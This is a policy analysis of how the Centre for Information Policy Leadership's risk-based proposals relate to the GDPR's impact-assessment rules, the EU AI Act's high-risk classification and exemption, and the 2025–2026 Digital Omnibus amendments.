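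### The rebuttable presumption of December 2016

Article 35 gives three examples of processing that requires a DPIA: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale processing of sensitive data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. It also requires national authorities to publish lists of other kinds of processing that need one. CIPL worried that such lists would ignore context. It proposed that each entry create a rebuttable presumption of high risk, which an organisation could overturn with an initial assessment of its own processing. It wanted the same flexibility for the three examples in the regulation.

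CIPL illustrated the problem with conference organisers who ask about dietary needs. A request for a kosher or diabetic meal can reveal someone's religion or health, but the organisers use the information for one purpose and soon delete it. CIPL argued that collecting it should not by itself count as high-risk. CIPL's example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a presumption is necessary, because the regulation's own example covers sensitive data only "on a large scale", which already excludes most conferences.

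CIPL thought that safeguards could downgrade processing from high to normal risk, and that an organisation which removed the high risk during the initial screening would need no DPIA. A hospital with excellent security could then rely on the quality of its safeguards to avoid the full assessment meant to test them. CIPL did expect organisations to be able to justify such decisions to a regulator. It also acknowledged that if the screening already considers safeguards and the remaining risk, the purpose of the later DPIA is unclear.

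The Article 29 Working Party accepted part of the proposal in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment*, finalised in October 2017. The guidelines list nine criteria, such as sensitive data, vulnerable people and innovative technology, and processing that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA. This is close to a rebuttable presumption, because a controller may still conclude that its processing is not high-risk if it documents its reasons and records the views of its data protection officer. The two-criteria rule also largely met CIPL's argument that new technology alone should never trigger a DPIA.

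But the authorities were more cautious than CIPL. They recommended a DPIA in doubtful cases, and they did not clearly extend the exception to the three examples in Article 35 itself, for which a DPIA "shall in particular be required". They gave illustrations, including a hospital that processes patients' health and genetic data, which they concluded needs a DPIA, and an online magazine that emails a general daily digest to its subscribers, which does not, even if the list is long.

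### How much of this came from CIPL

Judging by the dates, CIPL probably did not play a large role in shaping the text of the GDPR. Data protection authorities called for "scalable" obligations in February 2013, almost a year before CIPL launched its project. When the Working Party issued its statement in May 2014, the draft regulation already tied accountability, system design, documentation, security and impact assessments to risk. The member states' governments provisionally agreed their risk-based version of the controller's duties in October 2014, about six weeks before CIPL published its second paper. People at CIPL were promoting the idea by June 2013 and may have helped build support for it, but others were already working on it.

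A copy of the second paper's text is among the Dutch justice ministry's lobbying files on the GDPR, which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2014) published. The file's name includes the date 21 November 2014, two days before the date on CIPL's paper, and the initials of five Dutch research bodies, including the national research council and the association of universities. The name doesn't mention CIPL. One of these bodies may have obtained the draft that CIPL gave to its workshop participants on 18 November and sent it to the ministry to support its own case, but the file's name doesn't prove who sent it. The file's presence in the ministry also doesn't show that an official read it or changed a position because of it.

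Shared wording is also weak evidence of CIPL's influence on the GDPR. Both refer to the "likelihood and severity" of risks, but the Working Party had used both terms in May 2014, and the French regulator had built its method on them by 2012. CIPL also took some of its language from the authorities, including the phrase about a scalable and proportionate approach.

The 2017 guidelines are more likely to reflect CIPL's influence. CIPL wrote its December 2016 paper to inform them, and they resemble what it asked for. But the authorities could have reached the same result without CIPL, because they consulted the public before finalising the guidelines, and the test in Article 35 was already whether processing is "likely" to result in a high risk, which suggests judging each case individually.

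### Proposals to move the thresholds

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. LexBlog (2025) reported that controllers would have to notify the regulator of a breach only if it was likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a leaked draft that also included central lists of which processing needs a DPIA and which does not.

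The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor largely welcomed these changes in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they supported the higher threshold, the longer deadline and the proposals on DPIAs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also lists the breach proposal among those the opinion welcomed. Fewer trivial reports would leave regulators more time for serious ones, as CIPL argued in 2014.

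But raising the threshold for reporting a breach to the regulator to high risk would remove a check on controllers' assessments. At present, a regulator that receives a report of a breach rated as moderate can decide that the risk is high and order the controller to tell the people affected. Under the higher threshold, a controller that wrongly rated a breach as moderate would tell neither the regulator nor the victims, so the mistake would be much less likely to come to light.

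Other proposals would apply risk thresholds to rights, or to the scope of the law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the governments support simpler rules on informing people in some "low risk" situations. The club's members would lose little, since they know why the club has their addresses. But transparency is one of the rights that the Working Party said must hold regardless of risk.

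Written comments in a Council of the EU (2026) document dated 30 January include a much more far-reaching request, to exclude low-risk processing from the GDPR altogether as far as higher EU law permits. The Commission also wanted power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, stop being personal data for some organisations. Under the proposed article, which EDRi (2026) set out in a table of the amendments, those criteria would help organisations assess the risk that someone could re-identify the people in the data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wants a broad definition of personal data because companies can identify people by linking and comparing datasets.

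None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that their text keeps the 96-hour deadline and revises which breaches controllers must report. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group, had paused the talks there.

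In its 2016 recommendations, CIPL asked for lists of low-risk processing that needs no DPIA, and for consistency between countries. The package's central lists could provide both. But CIPL also argued that no list should make an activity high-risk regardless of context. A binding EU list of processing that always requires a DPIA would do that, unless controllers could show that their processing was not high-risk.

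## From high-risk data processing to high-risk AI

On 22 March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, CIPL published *Recommendations on Adopting a Risk-Based Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU*. CIPL wanted the law to cover only high-risk uses of AI, and organisations to calibrate their duties to the risks and benefits of each use. It also wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses and treat fines as a last resort.

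Much of this came from CIPL's privacy work. An organisation would do a quick pre-screening first, and a full impact assessment only if the use might be high-risk. The assessment would cover the likelihood, severity and scale of harm, the extent of human review, the safeguards, the benefits and the "reticence risk" of not using AI. Any examples of high-risk AI in the law would be rebuttable presumptions, as CIPL had proposed for the GDPR in 2016. Companies would need prior approval only where a high risk remained after safeguards, as it might with facial recognition in public places. The GDPR's rule on consulting the regulator is similar.

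CIPL had changed its position on two points since 2016. It now included harm to "society at large" in the assessment, although it had previously said organisations should not have to consider such harm. It also wrote that the benefit of a use "should not directly affect the risk classification", whereas in 2016 it had let the benefit change the risk score. This was inconsistent with its own list of things to consider when identifying high-risk uses, which included benefits and reticence risk.

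The proposal differs most from the GDPR in its treatment of low-risk cases. Controllers must follow the GDPR's basic rules even when their data is harmless, but CIPL wanted the AI law to exclude AI uses with little or no risk, leaving them to the GDPR and other existing laws. Its examples included spam filters, machine translation, content moderation and fraud detection. Some of these can do more harm than CIPL implies. For example, a bank's fraud filter that wrongly freezes a customer's account may leave her unable to pay her rent.

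### The retinopathy example

CIPL illustrated its rebuttable presumption with screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A clinic might use AI to sort retinal images so that patients with the most urgent cases don't wait weeks for an ophthalmologist. CIPL thought this might not be high-risk, because the AI does not make the final diagnosis. The use might be high-risk if the AI diagnosed patients and started treatment without medical review.

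Human review makes mistakes easier to catch, but triage determines how long each patient waits for that review. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 patients need urgent treatment and the AI identifies 45 of them. Those 45 see a doctor sooner, but the other five go to the back of the queue and may lose their sight before a doctor sees them and notices the mistake.

CIPL would compare this with the existing queue, in which all 50 might wait for weeks. Triage could easily be better, which is a good reason to use it, but the risk to the five patients is still serious. If the software were classified as high-risk, it could still be used, but the supplier would have to test it properly and could find out how many urgent cases it misses.

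The final Act doesn't let the supplier rebut the classification in such a case. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they normally would for software of this kind.

### The Commission's draft and CIPL's response

The draft the Commission published on 21 April 2021 banned a few uses of AI, imposed heavy duties on high-risk systems and required transparency for some others. High-risk systems included AI in certain regulated products and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A system with a listed purpose was high-risk even if it posed little danger in practice.

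In its response of 29 July 2021, CIPL said it was pleased that the draft "incorporates several recommendations" from its March paper. It welcomed the focus on high-risk uses rather than whole sectors, and the decision to let companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. It also welcomed a legal basis for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

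CIPL regretted that the draft AI Act did not clearly let organisations adjust their duties to risks and benefits. It wanted the Act to state that a company's own risk assessment determines how it meets each requirement. It also thought the list of high-risk systems too broad, because it included software that allocates tasks to employees as well as software that screens job applicants. CIPL called the requirement that training data be complete and free of errors unrealistic, since even expert labellers disagree and make mistakes. For general-purpose systems, it wanted the main responsibility to rest with the company that puts the system to a particular use, because the developer may not know what that use will be.

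CIPL also requested a change that would have made it harder to add uses to the list. The draft allowed the Commission to consider reports and documented allegations of harm, but CIPL wanted only final decisions by courts or administrative bodies to count. Such decisions can come years after the harm. In 2014, CIPL had itself suggested using complaints as evidence when scoring privacy risks.

### What the final Act adopted

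The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. CIPL also defines risk in terms of likelihood and severity, but the Act's wording is almost identical to that of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, so the definition probably came from product safety law.

Lawmakers also added an exemption that the draft had lacked. Under Article 6(3), an AI system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

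- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the EU AI Act's exemption from high-risk classification. To claim the exemption for any other system, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

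Software that finds duplicate job applications can therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules, but software that ranks applicants by their personal qualities can't, even if a recruiter checks the ranking, because it profiles them. Under CIPL's proposal, the supplier of the ranking software could have compared it to the triage of retinal images, since a person makes the final decision in both cases.

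Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must take this work into account when meeting the Act's other requirements, so the Act allows some calibration to risk, but it doesn't expressly allow calibration to benefits. Lawmakers also softened the rule on training data, which must now be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

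Lawmakers did not follow CIPL on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of these models have duties regardless of how customers use the models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

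| CIPL's request in March 2021 | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate only high-risk uses | No, it also had bans and transparency duties | No, and it added duties on general-purpose models |
| Let companies rebut the examples of high risk | No | Partly, under Article 6(3) |
| Calibrate duties to risk and benefit | Partly for risk, not expressly for benefit | The same |
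| Require prior approval only in a few cases | Largely | Largely |
| Give sandboxes a legal basis | Yes | Yes |

### How much of the Act came from CIPL

CIPL wrote that the draft "incorporates" its recommendations, implying that the Commission had taken them from its paper. Judging by the dates, the Commission probably did not take the main idea from it. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, had proposed five levels of risk in October 2019, with responses ranging from no special measures to a ban. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published on 17 February 2021, the digital rights group Access Now criticised the Commission for having already chosen a risk-based approach in its 2020 White Paper.

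The Act's tiers, which run from bans down to few or no duties, also resemble CIPL's proposal less than the German model, which CIPL had rejected as too complex for most organisations. Sandboxes were not new either, and CIPL's paper pointed to those of the British, Norwegian and French data protection authorities.

CIPL had an earlier chance to influence the Commission when it responded to the White Paper in June 2020, but taking part in a consultation is weak evidence of influence. The law professor Martin Ebers reports in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations but used closed questions with suggested answers, and in some areas departed from the respondents' consensus. He draws on a detailed study of how the proposal came about, Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023).

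CIPL is more likely to have influenced Article 6(3), since it resembles a rebuttable presumption and lawmakers added it after CIPL's paper. However, CIPL's July 2021 response did not include its earlier proposal for rebuttable presumptions. The governments' text of December 2022 exempted listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's text of June 2023 required a significant risk. Neither phrase came from CIPL's 2021 papers, and any company with a harmless product on the list had a reason to want an exemption. An amendment that copied CIPL's wording, or a negotiator's account that credited CIPL, would be much stronger evidence than the resemblance.

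CIPL might also have influenced the Act indirectly, through the GDPR. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, traces the EU's preference for risk-based digital regulation to the discussions that preceded the GDPR. But CIPL probably played only a small part in those discussions.

### Too much reliance on risk, or too little

In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue that the Act's move from rights to risk weakens its protection of human rights. Daniel Leufer works for Access Now, and Fanny Hidvegi led its work on AI until 2024. In the February 2021 article, they and Estelle Massé asked for a rights-based law "like the GDPR" and objected to relying on risk mitigation by companies with a vested interest in the technology.

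The GDPR is a less clear alternative than this suggests, because many of its duties also depend on risk. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that in both the GDPR and the AI Act, rights serve in practice to manage risks and balance interests. But people's rights under the GDPR do not depend on a risk category. The AI Act creates few individual rights, and one of them, the Article 86 right to an explanation of certain significant decisions about oneself, applies only if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III.

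Suppose a provider wrongly decides that its recruitment software is exempt. If the software helps an employer reject an applicant, the AI Act entitles her to an explanation, but the employer will probably refuse to give one because the provider has said the system is not high-risk. She keeps her rights under the GDPR, so she can still ask for her data, but she would have to challenge the provider's classification to get the explanation.

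Ebers makes nearly the opposite complaint. He supports risk-based regulation but thinks important parts of the Act are not risk-based. He acknowledges research support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and says the paper reflects his own expertise and independent research.

One of Ebers's objections is that the AI Act does not weigh benefits against risks. Some opaque AI systems are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act lets a manufacturer accept some opacity in return for accuracy.

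Ebers also objects that lawmakers fixed the categories in advance, with little evidence for their choices. Tools that improve the language of a document can fall within Annex III, and the provider then has to justify an exemption. A care robot that talks to elderly people may escape the high-risk rules because it is not a medical device. He considers the computing threshold for general-purpose models arbitrary too, since models below it can be just as risky. He reports that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

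CIPL's Natascha Gerlach had made a similar argument in *The case of the EU AI Act*, an opinion piece for the IAPP. It dates from the first half of 2023, when Parliament was still debating its amendments, so it concerns the draft Act. Gerlach called the Commission's original approach "welcome" and criticised the "ever-expanding list" of high-risk systems. In 2021, however, CIPL had thought the original list too broad. Gerlach also wanted every risk assessment to consider the benefits of using AI and the risks of not using it.

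Gerlach cited a survey by the organisation appliedAI, in which 33 to 50 per cent of start-ups thought their technology might be high-risk. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent in its impact assessment. The survey shows that many companies were worried, but it does not measure how many systems the final Act covers. The start-ups were judging a draft before lawmakers had agreed the final exemption, and they may not be typical of everyone who develops AI.

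Judging each case separately would avoid some of the errors Ebers describes, but CIPL would leave the judgement to the company, which saves money if it finds that the risk is low. A fixed list causes unnecessary paperwork for some harmless products, but it lets a regulator act without disproving each company's assessment first. Article 6(3) is a reasonable compromise because it allows exceptions to the list but makes the provider justify them.

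Adding a general test of benefits would worsen the problem that Leufer and Hidvegi describe. Ebers himself says that fundamental rights are hard to reconcile with a risk-based approach, because even immense harm to an individual can be dismissed in trade-offs across society. A recruitment tool might fill thousands of jobs faster while unfairly rejecting a few disabled applicants. The total benefit could exceed the total harm, but the tool would still discriminate against those applicants.

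### The AI omnibus of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a separate part of its Digital Omnibus. CIPL held a workshop on the proposals and published its conclusions in March 2026 in *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. CIPL opposed a separate legal category for "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, arguing that the Act's definition of AI already covers them and that a new category would create overlaps and soon become outdated.

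CIPL also supported the Commission's proposal to end registration for listed systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. It argued that authorities might be unable to review so many entries, and that the GDPR had already removed a similar duty to notify regulators of data processing.

The GDPR is a weak precedent here. It abolished a general duty that covered much routine processing. The AI Act's duty covers only systems with a listed purpose whose providers claim an exemption, which is where a provider is most likely to have classified a risky system as harmless. A regulator may not have time to read every entry, but it can search the database for recruitment tools and ask their providers for the full assessments.

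Parliament and the Council both rejected the proposal to end registration, according to the legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It keeps the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entries. A provider must still state which condition of Article 6(3) it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons. It must keep its full assessment and give it to the authorities on request.

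The regulation came closer to what CIPL wanted on agentic AI, although this doesn't show that CIPL's report changed the outcome. The regulation doesn't define the term or add special duties for such systems. "Agentic AI" appears only in a list of codes that specify which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine.

The regulation also postpones the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CIPL had asked for fixed dates like these, but it had also asked for at least 12 months between the completion of technical standards and the start of the duties, which the regulation does not guarantee.

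Lawmakers went further than CIPL wanted on sexual images. CIPL had asked them to distinguish tools designed for abuse from general-purpose tools with legitimate uses. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned providers from marketing a general-purpose tool if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. CIPL also failed to persuade lawmakers to let companies keep sensitive data to check continuously for bias. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

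National authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to get their sandboxes running, and the Commission's AI Office may set up an EU-wide one. CIPL wanted data protection authorities to be formally involved only in cases that raise complex GDPR questions, but the regulation requires their involvement whenever a sandbox project processes personal data.

The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. Providers will need them to decide what counts as a "narrow procedural task" or "preparatory" work, and therefore when they can use the exemption in Article 6(3).
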